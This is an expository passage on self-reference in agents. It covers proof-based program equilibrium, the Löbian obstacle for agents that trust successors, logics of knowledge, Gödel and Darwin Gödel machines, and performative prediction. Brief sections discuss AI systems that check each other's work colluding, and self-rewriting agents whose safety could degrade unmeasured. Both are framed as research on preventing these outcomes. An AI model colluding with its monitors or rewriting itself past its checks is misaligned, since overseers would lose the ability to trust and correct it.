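Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, apply the theorem to a bounded FairBot that they call DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation":

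```
define DUPOC_k(opponent):
    if S proves "opponent cooperates with DUPOC_k" in at most k characters, cooperate
    otherwise, defect
```

When two DUPOCs meet, both cooperate if k is large. This follows from the theorem, which applies because if S proves in k characters that DUPOC cooperates with its copy, DUPOC finds the proof and cooperates. After five minutes' discussion, about 95% of some 100 computer science students and faculty answered that both would defect, since it seems that each must prove that the other proves that it proves something, and so on, until both run out of room.

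For large k, two copies of the mirror-image program CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection", defect against each other, by the same argument with the actions swapped. This happens even though CUPOD looks friendlier because it cooperates by default.

Programs like DUPOC can cooperate even when their code and search limits differ. Critch proved that two such programs cooperate if each does so whenever it finds a proof that the other will. Their search limits must be high enough and must grow sufficiently with the length of the opponent's code. A similar result holds for programs that randomize. If each cooperates with probability *q* once it has proved that the other cooperates with probability at least *q*, then for large k and *q* = 0.9, both cooperate at least 80% of the time.

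Checking every string of characters in alphabetical order would take far too long, since the number of strings grows exponentially with their length. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem does not depend on the order of the search. If both programs checked the proof of mutual cooperation first, they would stop almost at once. This makes cooperation practical between programs whose designers anticipated each other's reasoning, but it doesn't help a program facing an unfamiliar opponent.

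### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates, but could not prove it. An argument from the apparent symmetry between the two programs fails if the formal system treats "cooperate" and "defect" differently, for instance because a statement about one has a shorter proof than the corresponding statement about the other.

Duclaux and colleagues remove this difference by specifying the formal system. They use Peano arithmetic with two extra symbols for the actions and an axiom that one of these symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1, without fixing which is which. They measure a proof's length by its number of symbols. Swapping the two action symbols throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length, and the outcome follows for every k.

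1. DUPOC searches for a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD searches for a proof that DUPOC defects. If we swap the actions, each search turns into the other, so both succeed or both fail.
2. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect. DUPOC would then have a proof of a falsehood, which is impossible because the system is sound.
3. So both searches fail. DUPOC defects, its default, and CUPOD cooperates, its own default.

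This settles the question only for systems with the same symmetry, whereas Critch and colleagues had left the choice of system largely open. But working with a specific system also makes it possible to prove a bound on the overhead of introspection, E(k), which Critch and colleagues had assumed grows in proportion to k. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound for their system, a polynomial of degree 16, and show that it suffices for the bounded Löb theorem.

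They also correct an error about DIMCID, a program that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues had stated that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot, but it defects against every opponent once k is large enough. Any proof that DIMCID defects can be trivially extended to prove the conditional, because the "if" part is then false. Such a proof would therefore make DIMCID defect, and by the bounded Löb theorem it follows that DIMCID does defect. Its proof of the conditional is spurious, like the one in the $5 and $10 problem.

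### When a search has to prove that another search failed

Barasz and colleagues expected their results to carry over to programs with limited proof searches, but this is still uncertain for PrudentBot. Duclaux and colleagues construct a version that looks for both of its proofs within k symbols. It defects against CooperateBot, as it should, but they cannot determine whether it cooperates with DUPOC or with a copy of itself.

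The difficulty is the DefectBot test, where PrudentBot must prove that DUPOC defects against DefectBot. To do so, it has to prove that DUPOC's search finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. The unbounded PrudentBot does this by assuming that PA is consistent. The bounded PrudentBot needs a proof, within k symbols, that there is no contradiction among proofs of about k symbols. Such a proof exists at some length, because only finitely many proofs need checking, but nobody knows whether a short enough one exists. If one does, PrudentBot cooperates with DUPOC and with its own copy. Otherwise it defects against both.

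Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, a proof-checking system. The formalization has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, with no gaps and no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. It covers all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program with itself, and determines the outcome of 69. The other nine depend on the open question about short consistency proofs. Most outcomes hold only above some value of k that the proofs do not specify, so a programmer cannot use the theorems to decide how long a search to allow.

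### Simulation that stops at random

A program can also make MirrorBot's method work by giving the loop a chance to end. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program of this kind in 2019. With a 5% chance of stopping, it is:

```
define GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability 0.05, cooperate
    otherwise, run opponent on the code of GroundedFairBot
        and return whatever it returns
```

When two copies meet, each run either cooperates at once or starts another run, so the chain is certain to end, after 20 runs on average. The last run cooperates and all the earlier ones copy it, so both programs always cooperate. In Kripke's theory, a grounded sentence needs a starting point that does not depend on the rest of the circle, and the random stop provides one here. Reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about programs that can consult them, also use randomness where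 self-reference would otherwise have no consistent result.

GroundedFairBot runs a small risk of being exploited. It cooperates with DefectBot 5% of the time, so DefectBot's average payoff is 0.05 × 11 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.5, and GroundedFairBot's is 0.95. An owner would still do better by submitting a cooperator, which would get 10. In general, an opponent that cooperates with probability *q* faces cooperation with probability 0.05 + 0.95*q*, so its average payoff is 1.5 + 8.5*q*. This is highest when *q* = 1, so two GroundedFairBots are a program equilibrium.

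This method requires running the opponent's code many times, but it needs no formal system or proofs. Oesterheld argued that it also takes less computation than formal verification, while Critch and colleagues answer that a well-ordered proof search could take even less. The advantage of proof is clearer in security, since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector.

### Programs that know only part of the code

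In practice, an agent may know only how another has behaved in tests, or which company built it. Duclaux and colleagues study this case because AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work might collude. In that setting, the goal is to prevent mutual cooperation.

Partial information about the opponent's program provably makes no difference if each player can change what its own program does without changing what the opponent observes. A player could then replace a cooperating program with a defecting one that looks the same, and the opponent would still cooperate. If each player uses a single program, the only possible equilibrium outcomes are therefore those of the ordinary game, in this case mutual defection. Tests deter defection only if a program cannot distinguish them from the real interaction.

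The experiments used eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, TitForTatBot, OBot, DUPOC and CUPOD. Each program received the probability of each of the eight being its opponent, instead of the opponent's code. It determined which of the eight it would cooperate with, and cooperated if their total probability reached a threshold called its *caution*.

Programs were hard to tell apart if they behaved alike in one version of the experiment, or if they had similar code in the other. In both versions, *transparency* was the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removed, from 0 to 1. Duclaux and colleagues varied transparency in steps of 0.01. At each step they calculated the equilibria and simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common.

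With full transparency, all 1,000 simulated populations ended in complete cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. Below full transparency, complete cooperation appeared abruptly at a transparency level that depended on how cautious the programs were.

| Caution | Transparency needed, signals based on behaviour | Transparency needed, signals based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
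| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For example, when caution was 0.8 and signals were based on behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but every population reached complete cooperation at 0.48. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled without settling.

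These exact thresholds deserve little weight because they come from eight hand-picked programs and assume that the short consistency proofs PrudentBot would need do not exist. If such proofs do exist, cooperation still prevails at high transparency, but at high caution it also appears in separate ranges of low transparency, so there is no single threshold.

### Language models as provers

The researchers designed the definitions and theorem statements, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the Lean code. One such agent also produced some of the proofs about how particular pairs of programs play. Lean checks every step, so the theorems are as reliable as if a person had written them.

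This is evidence that a language model can read two short programs and, with a proof checker's help, establish how they will behave toward each other, but not that language models would cooperate for DUPOC's reasons when they are the players. The theorems apply to a program that is certain to cooperate once it has found a proof, and nobody has shown that a language model follows such a rule. Duclaux and colleagues expect greater transparency to increase cooperation between language models too, but their experiments did not include language models as players.

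## Agents that trust or rewrite their own reasoning

The programs in the open-source Prisoner's Dilemma prove what an opponent is about to do. An agent may also have to judge reasoning that has not happened yet, such as that of a helper it builds or of its own code after a rewrite. *Embedded Agency* counts this among the basic difficulties of agents that are part of their own environment, because such an agent can modify the parts it thinks with. An agent cannot predict everything a smarter future version of itself will do, so it has to approve that version on general grounds. The natural ground would be that the future version acts only on what it can prove, which an agent that itself acts only on proofs cannot use.

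### The Löbian obstacle

Let T be the formal system in which the agent reasons, and let □P mean that T proves P. To trust its own proofs, the agent needs □P → P for every sentence P. By Löb's theorem, T proves □P → P only when it already proves P. Adding the axiom "whatever T proves is true" gives a stronger system, but the axiom does not cover that system's own proofs. If we word the axiom to cover them too, then by Löb's theorem the system proves every sentence, including 1 = 0.

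In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem this creates for an agent that builds another agent, and named it the *Löbian obstacle*. Suppose that an agent, the builder, takes an action only if T proves that the action achieves a goal G. The builder considers activating a successor that follows the same rule, so it tries to derive G from the assumption that it activates the successor.

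1. The successor takes some action b. (Supposition, and what the builder knows about the successor)
2. The successor takes b only if □(b → G). (The successor's code)
3. □(b → G). (Lines 1 and 2)
4. b → G. (Line 3, if □(b → G) → (b → G))
5. G. (Lines 1 and 4)

The builder reaches line 3, so it knows that the successor will have a proof that its action achieves G. It cannot reach line 4, because T does not prove the conditional required for that step. If the builder knew which action b was, it could look for its own proof of b → G. But then it would have to do the successor's thinking in advance, and there would be little point in having a successor. The same derivation also fails when the successor is a rewritten version of the builder.

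*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes milder cases. In one, an agent may act once it has established a sentence A, and an assistant that uses the same formal system reports that it has proved A. The agent now knows □A (that A is provable) but not A, so it has to check the assistant's proof line by line, although it already knows that the check will succeed. In another, the agent proves that a proof of A exists, but that proof is too long for anyone to write down.

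We could fix both cases by telling the agent to treat □A as permission for whatever A permits, but this leaves other cases unsolved. For example, the agent might prove "A or □A" without being able to prove either half.

The agent might also need "for every n, P(n)" when it can prove only "for every n, T proves P(n)". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether some system could always derive the first statement from the second. Weaver shows that no consistent system with a computable list of axioms and enough arithmetic can. Let P(n) be "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T can prove that it proves every P(n). If n is not such a code, a finite calculation confirms this, and if it is, T proves everything, including P(n). If T could then derive "for every n, P(n)", it would prove its own consistency, contrary to Gödel's second theorem.

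### Successors that use weaker systems

An agent can trust the proofs of a system weaker than its own. Let T₀ be the original system. T₁ is T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ is T₁ plus the same principle about T₁, and so on. A builder that reasons in T₁₀ can complete the derivation above for a successor that reasons in T₉, because T₁₀ contains the conditional that line 4 requires.

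This lets the builder approve a successor, but each handover uses up a level. After ten handovers the agent reasons in T₀ and can no longer approve a successor of the same design. The designer can start at a higher level but has to choose it in advance. The mathematics also gets weaker with each handover, which an agent that improves itself should not have to accept.

Researchers therefore look for properties that an agent can pass on without weakening them. *Seeking collaborators* says that a set of properties *tiles* if, whenever an agent and its successor both have them, self-modification will not change them. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to construct an endless series of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive strength.

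In the *parametric* variant, a symbol κ replaces the definite number of levels. According to *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, an agent of this kind never discovers anything about κ, and it can always approve another like itself. This addresses the worry that the series must still be finite in practice because some agent will eventually discover that κ is smaller than its own place in the line. The early results cover only agents that accept any action good enough for the goal and agents that improve on some fallback plan, not agents that look for the best plan.

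Stuart Armstrong pointed out that probabilistic agents may avoid the obstacle altogether, because they can be confident that T's theorems are true without having to prove it. He did not show that such agents tile. Demski and colleagues sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

### Systems that verify their own soundness in a limited sense

Weaver's solution replaces truth with *assertibility*. A sentence P is assertible, written ■P, if there is a perfect rational justification for it, whether or not that justification is a proof in a particular formal system. Weaver accepts capture (P → ■P) as an axiom but leaves out release (■P → P), because accepting release would mean accepting that every justification is sound, including any that used release itself. He also gives up the law of excluded middle for sentences that contain ■.

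These restrictions make the liar harmless. Let L be equivalent to ¬■L.

1. Suppose L. Then ¬■L by the definition of L, and ■L by capture. So ¬L.
2. ■¬L. (Line 1, capture)
3. ■L → ■⊥. (Line 2, since two assertible sentences that contradict each other make a contradiction assertible)

The argument ends there. With release, line 1 would also give ¬■L, which is L, and the system would be inconsistent. With excluded middle, either ■L or ¬■L would hold, and ■⊥ would follow in both cases.

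Weaver adds ■ and its axioms to a system of arithmetic, along with an axiom stating that all the other axioms are assertible. The new system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, by going through a derivation line by line and using the fact that each axiom is assertible and modus ponens preserves assertibility. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the system proves □P → ■P and never □P → P.

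Finally, he gives the agent a rule that whenever P permits an action, ■P permits it too. This solves all four cases he describes. For instance, if an assistant reports a proof of A, the agent infers ■A and may act. The agent also infers ■A from "A or □A", by capture if A holds and by the system's own theorem if □A holds.

The drawback is that the agent can never infer A from ■A. It acts on ■A because its designers told it to. They rely on a theorem that Weaver proves from outside the system: if the original arithmetical axioms are true, the enlarged system never proves ■P, ■■P and so on for any false sentence P of arithmetic. It is not enough for the axioms to be consistent. PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" is a consistent system, but its enlarged version proves ■(0 = 1).

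Activating a successor that acts on its own is still a problem, because the builder has to approve all the successor's future judgements at once. Weaver suggests that the successor might be allowed only to prove theorems, not to act, or that an agent might rewrite only certain parts of its code. Otherwise he needs an infinite series of number symbols κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, each greater than the next. The builder may take an action if it proves that the action leads to G with κ₁ copies of ■ in front. The successor needs a proof with κ₂ copies. The system's theorem about itself shows that the successor's proof is assertible, which puts one more ■ in front of G. Since κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, G then has the κ₁ copies that the builder requires.

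Ordinary whole numbers cannot decrease forever, so the symbols cannot all stand for ordinary numbers. The axioms about them are still consistent, because any proof uses only finitely many of the symbols, and we can always find ordinary numbers for those. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some very large number that nobody has specified, and doubts that the problem as posed can be solved without such devices. This seems a serious drawback for an agent that was supposed to know that its successor would achieve G.

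### Knowledge as a predicate

The logician Richard Montague had found a similar difficulty for knowledge in 1963. Suppose that a theory with enough arithmetic for the diagonal lemma has a predicate Know, which applies to sentences through their code numbers, and that it obeys two principles:

- *Truth*: Know⟨P⟩ → P, for every sentence P.
- *Necessitation*: if the theory proves P, it proves Know⟨P⟩.

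The theory is then inconsistent.

1. D ↔ ¬Know⟨D⟩. (Diagonal lemma)
2. Know⟨D⟩ → D. (Truth)
3. ¬Know⟨D⟩. (Lines 1 and 2, since if D were known it would be true, and so not known)
4. D. (Lines 1 and 3)
5. Know⟨D⟩. (Line 4, necessitation)

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. The proof is shorter than Löb's and assumes less, because it uses neither distribution nor introspection. It does not apply to provability or Weaver's assertibility, because both lack the truth principle.

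Ahrenbach's argument against the standard logics of knowledge and belief needs introspection because it uses Löb's theorem. In S5, the usual logic of knowledge, an agent that does not know something knows that it does not know it. Together with the principle that whatever is known is true, this *negative introspection* implies *positive introspection*: an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. KD45, the usual logic of belief, has positive introspection for belief as an axiom. Jaakko Hintikka's logic of knowledge drops negative introspection but keeps positive introspection, so it still becomes inconsistent if it includes self-referential sentences.

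Ahrenbach proposes two replacements that drop both kinds of introspection, for knowledge and for belief. Both still assume that knowledge is true, that it implies belief, and that beliefs are consistent. They differ in a further condition on belief:

- *Reasonable belief*: an agent believes P only if it does not believe that it fails to know P.
- *Supported belief*: an agent believes P only if it does not know that it fails to know P.

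A stronger condition, that an agent believes P only if it believes that it knows P, would bring back introspection for belief and with it Löb's theorem. Even the weaker conditions exclude some ordinary states of mind. For example, neither logic allows someone who holds one ticket in a large lottery to believe that it will lose while knowing that she does not know this.

A more serious problem is that both logics keep truth and necessitation for knowledge, the two principles in Montague's proof. Ahrenbach shows that Löb's theorem is not derivable in his logics and therefore calls them Löb-safe. But if the logics are allowed to contain a sentence provably equivalent to "the agent does not know this sentence", the derivation in lines 1 to 5 still works. Removing introspection therefore does not make self-reference safe for an agent whose knowledge satisfies truth and necessitation.

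### Whether a logic of knowledge needs such sentences

Defenders of S5 can reply that the logic has no self-referential sentences. In a modal logic, "the agent knows that" is an operator that attaches to a sentence, as "not" does, rather than a predicate applied to sentences' code numbers. The diagonal lemma therefore does not apply, and nothing guarantees that a sentence like D exists.

The logic is consistent without them, as shown by a model with only one possible situation, in which the agent knows every truth. All the axioms of S5 hold in this model, and no contradiction does. D would have to be true there if and only if it was not true, so the model contains no such sentence. *Montague's Paradox without Necessitation* (2016) warns against relying on proofs that these logics are sound, since inconsistent premises can prove the soundness of anything. The warning is fair in general, but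 this model is simple enough to check by hand.

Ahrenbach answers that human-like agents understand such sentences, and that logicians already add circular definitions to these logics when they study common knowledge. A fact P is common knowledge if a sentence C holds, where C is equivalent to "P, and everybody knows C".

This example supports him less than he suggests. The definition of C causes no trouble in the model with one situation, where C is equivalent to P. The paradoxical sentences mention themselves after a "not" or in the "if" part of a conditional, and C does neither. Economists can therefore keep using S5 to study common knowledge among bidders.

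The defence fails for an agent that reasons about its own code. Such an agent can express arithmetic, and if it takes "knowing P" to mean that its own program can derive P, then knowledge is a property of the code numbers of sentences. The diagonal lemma then guarantees that D exists, whether or not the designer wants it.

### The Gödel machine

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an agent that would change its own code only after proving that the change was worthwhile. His *Gödel machine* starts with a program that interacts with its environment and a second program that searches for proofs. The axioms for the search describe the machine's hardware, its code, its environment and the utility it should maximise. When the search finds a proof that switching to a new program would increase expected utility, the machine switches. It can change any part of its code, including the proof search.

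The Löbian obstacle threatens this last feature. If the machine replaces its proof search, the benefit depends partly on later changes that the new search will approve. To show that those changes will be good, the machine must show that what the new search proves is true, the same requirement as in line 4 of the builder's derivation. The machine has less difficulty with changes whose benefit does not depend on later proofs, such as a faster way to sort a list.

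A more immediate difficulty is that nobody can in practice prove whether a change to an AI system will be beneficial without making restrictive assumptions, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. For example, giving a code-writing program a new testing tool looks like an improvement, but a tool that helps the program in one setup may hinder it in another.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

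Their own system tests each change instead of proving anything about it. It begins with a single *coding agent*, which consists of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Then it repeats a cycle:

1. Pick a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring. Every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
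3. The system tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The archive lets the system build on agents that are not currently the best. On one benchmark, the best agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 cycles on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, which asks for repairs to existing Python projects, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. They reported these scores:

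| Test | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, for the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, for the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

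The evolved agents could view files by line and replace particular strings, while the starting agent could only handle whole files. They also made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best. In a comparison run where the starting agent made all the modifications, progress soon levelled off. This supports the idea that agents that are better at programming are also better at improving themselves. The gain with other language models also supports this idea, though the agent evolved on Polyglot improved only a little on SWE-bench.

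The self-reference in this system is limited. An agent rewrites the code it uses to perform tasks, but the language model never changes. The rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive determine which agents continue, and these rules are also fixed and outside the agents' control.

Later systems relax some of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a system in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants, not just its own score. This criterion is closer to Schmidhuber's idea, since the value of a rewrite includes the value of the rewrites it leads to. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

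### What testing cannot guarantee

A proof that a change is beneficial covers every case the axioms allow, while a test covers only the chosen tasks, and its result is uncertain even for those. The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used in the search but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. Some drop is expected when the same score is used both to select the best agent and to evaluate it.

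The difference between proof and testing grows with the number of rewrites. If every rewrite provably preserves some property, a thousand rewrites preserve it too. If tests establish only a 99% probability that each rewrite preserves it, and the risks are independent, the chance that it survives 80 rewrites is about 45%.

A benchmark may also measure the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if the tests leave out safety, repeated selection could make an agent's behaviour steadily worse in ways the scores do not measure. They ran every agent in an isolated environment with time limits, monitored the changes, recorded each agent's ancestry, and found no harmful behaviour. These precautions limit the damage from a bad rewrite but do not show that the next rewrite will be good.

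A Gödel machine with false axioms about its environment could still prove that a harmful change was beneficial. A middle course is to require proof of something narrower than overall benefit. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that each modification a program makes to itself should come with a proof, so that chosen properties of the system, such as never deleting a file without permission, hold however often it changes. She argues that progress in program verification and language models makes this worth trying.

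Critics of the work on the Löbian obstacle have long pointed out that engineers routinely prove facts about particular programs, even though no method works for all programs. Amin's proposal uses this by letting a system check the proof attached to each new version without ever proving that all its future versions will be safe. To draw that general conclusion, the engineers must assume that the formal system proves only truths, which they can do even though the system cannot prove it.

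## How causal self-reference differs from logical self-reference

When an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its code, the old version runs before the new one. The change may make the agent worse, but it cannot produce a contradiction, because the two versions are distinct. The Löbian obstacle, by contrast, arises when a formal system has to prove that its own proofs are sound, with no separation in time between the system giving the proof and the system the proof is about.

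*Logical self-reference* occurs when a condition that mentions a sentence, definition or program fixes the content or value of that same sentence, definition or program. It has the form

x = f(x)

where both sides hold at once. As the examples with two bills showed, such an equation may have one solution, several or none.

*Causal self-reference* occurs when a choice, belief or prediction is among the causes of the state of affairs it is about. It has the form

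x(t+1) = f(x(t))

where x(t) could be today's forecast and x(t+1) the event that follows it. Whatever the forecast is, something happens next, so the process always has an outcome, even if f has no fixed point.

Self-reference is logical if we cannot coherently describe a mismatch between the x on the right and the x on the left, and causal if we can. For example, the program contrary() returns 5 if contrary() returns 10. We cannot coherently describe a case where the output in the condition is 10 and the output of the program is 5, because they are the same output. But we can describe a bank that survives although a newspaper predicted its failure, because the prediction and the bank's fate are separate events.

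### An agent that defies its forecast

Suppose that somebody hands an agent a forecast of its choice between the $5 bill and the $10 bill, and the agent does the opposite:

```
define defy(forecast):
    if forecast = 10, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

The function from forecasts to actions is the same in defy() as in contrary(), and it has no fixed point. Yet defy() always stops after one comparison and returns a bill. The forecast is then false without contradiction, whereas calling the liar sentence false implies that it is also true.

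No forecast that reaches defy() can be correct, however much the forecaster knows and however fast its computer is. The agent is still predictable, because a second forecaster who sees the first forecast and withholds its own from defy() can predict the action perfectly. The example is also consistent with *determinism*, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, since defy() is itself a deterministic program.

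A forecaster in the same world as such an agent can therefore be accurate only if the agent learns nothing that depends on the forecast. Newcomb's problem meets this condition because the box that would reveal the forecast is opaque.

The contradiction returns if we require the forecaster to always announce its forecast to defy() and always be right. The forecast must then equal the action, which gives us x = f(x) again. So no such forecaster exists, just as the barber in the comparison with Russell's paradox does not exist.

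### Can a public forecast be correct?

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term *self-fulfilling prophecy* for a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. A *self-defeating* prediction leads people to act in a way that makes it false. Social scientists then worried that they could never make correct predictions in public, since people would react to the predictions. In 1954 Herbert Simon answered this worry for election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* answered it for market prices.

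Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast p of the share of the vote that a candidate will get, and some voters turn against a candidate who looks like winning. The candidate then gets the share

f(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p

A forecast of 60% produces a vote of 50%, so it is wrong. But the pollster can find a forecast that stays right after voters react to it by solving p = 0.8 − 0.5p, which gives p = 0.8/1.5, or about 53.3%.

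Such a forecast exists whenever f is continuous (it has no jumps) and its values stay between 0 and 1. The error f(p) − p is then zero or positive at p = 0, and zero or negative at p = 1. Since the error is also continuous, it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, and that p is a correct forecast. Both 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which generalizes this argument to forecasts of several quantities at once.

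The proof does not provide a method for finding the correct forecast. A pollster who does not know f might run the same poll before a series of similar elections and publish each result as the next forecast. The table compares the first group of voters with a second group that reacts more strongly, f(p) = 1.2 − 1.4p, cut off at 0 and 1. Each number is the vote that the forecast above it produces.

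| Election | f(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p | f(p) = 1.2 − 1.4p |
|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.550 | 0.696 |
| 3 | 0.525 | 0.226 |
| 4 | 0.538 | 0.884 |
| 5 | 0.531 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.534 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.533 | 0 |

The second group also has a correct forecast, 0.5, but each round multiplies the distance from it by 1.4, until the forecasts swing between 0 and 1 forever. In the first group, each round halves the distance. So a correct forecast can exist even if the pollster never reaches it by learning from mistakes. A pollster who knows f can publish 0.5 immediately.

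### What the 1954 result leaves out

The continuity assumption is not strictly true, because voters come in whole numbers and so the actual vote share moves in small jumps. If voters react at different forecast levels, the best forecast is off by only a fraction of one vote. The error can be much larger if many voters react at the same level, for example if a party's supporters all stay at home once a forecast puts it above 50%.

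The forecaster also needs to know how far people will believe the forecast, because the correct forecast depends on this, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. Suppose that half of the voters in the first group ignore polls, and that 60% of these vote for the candidate. The function becomes 0.3 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5p), or 0.7 − 0.25p, and the correct forecast rises from 53.3% to 56%. If nobody believes the forecaster, f is constant and a public forecast is no harder than a secret one.

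Palacio-Vera's own model divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road that they expect to be crowded are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. Both groups correct their expectations after each mistake. With enough hermits, the population settles into one stable state. A forecaster who could predict that state in secret can also predict it in public, even without knowing how many people believe the forecast. If nearly everybody is a tracker, a forecast that people fully believe can come true even where a secret forecast would have failed, so the forecaster needs credibility.

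Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

The voters in the table move away from the side forecast to lead, but real voters may not. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* reports a survey experiment in which people who learned that a party was gaining became more likely to vote for it, and found no sign of sympathy votes for parties that were losing. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, treat both reactions as real. They attribute the shift towards leading parties to quick, unreflective judgement and the shift towards trailing ones to concerns about fairness. If the shift towards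 leading parties is stronger, f slopes upwards. Repeated forecasts then approach a fixed point from one side instead of alternating around it, but there may be several fixed points to choose from.

### When retraining settles down

Machine learning has the same problem on a larger scale. If a bank predicts that an applicant will default, it may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions *performative*. Practitioners usually respond by retraining the model on the new data, which changes people's behaviour again.

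Let θ stand for the model's adjustable numbers, or parameters, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model. A loss function measures how badly the model does on each data point. Retraining picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous parameters produced:

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(θ(t))

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

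ε < γ/β

The three constants have the following meanings.

- ε is the *sensitivity* of the data. If the parameters change by one unit, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε units. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn the first into the second.
- β is the *smoothness* of the loss. The gradient of the loss, which indicates how the loss responds to a small change in the parameters, changes by at most β units when either the data or the parameters change by one unit.
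- γ is the *strong convexity* of the loss. It sets a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards on either side of its lowest point.

A one-unit change in the model moves the data by at most ε, which shifts the gradient by at most εβ. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, its minimum moves by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, the changes to the model shrink toward zero with each round of retraining.

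For the poll, using the squared error (y − p)² as the loss makes β and γ both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. In this case ε is the steepness of f, which is 0.5 for the first group of voters and 1.4 for the second.

Perdomo and colleagues show that all three assumptions are needed by constructing, for each one, a case where it fails and retraining never settles. In one case, the loss is βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the data respond by y = εθ. This loss has no curvature in θ, so the best θ is always at one end of the range. If y is even slightly positive, the best choice is −1, which makes y negative, and then the best choice is 1. The model alternates between −1 and 1 however small ε is, unless it starts at exactly 0.

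Another of their examples is a probabilistic version of defy(). The outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least 1/2 and 1 if it is lower, so no stable forecast exists and retraining yields 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that jumps like the one at 1/2 commonly arise when people act on a prediction only if it crosses a threshold, as a bank does when it rejects every applicant above a certain risk.

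The condition is sufficient for retraining to converge but not necessary, as a bank run will illustrate below. It is easier to meet when the model affects only part of the data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if a share α of the data does not respond to the model, the factor εβ/γ shrinks by the factor 1 − α. If 40% of the second group of voters ignored the polls, the factor of 1.4 would fall to 0.84, and the forecasts would converge. The stable model may still change over time if the unresponsive part of the data changes for other reasons.

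### Stable, honest and accurate are different things

A stable model may not have the lowest loss. Suppose the probability that an event happens is 0.1 + 0.8p after a forecast of p. The only stable forecast is 0.5, and its average squared error is 0.25. A forecast of 1 raises the probability to 0.9 and has an average squared error of only 0.1. This forecast overstates the probability, but it also makes the event easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the overstatement adds. Every other forecast also does better than 0.5.

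*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that, for any strength of convexity γ, retraining can converge to the worst possible model. In its example, this happens whenever ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model is within 2Lε/γ of every model with minimal loss, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. But this bounds only the distance between the parameters, and the loss can still be highest at the stable point.

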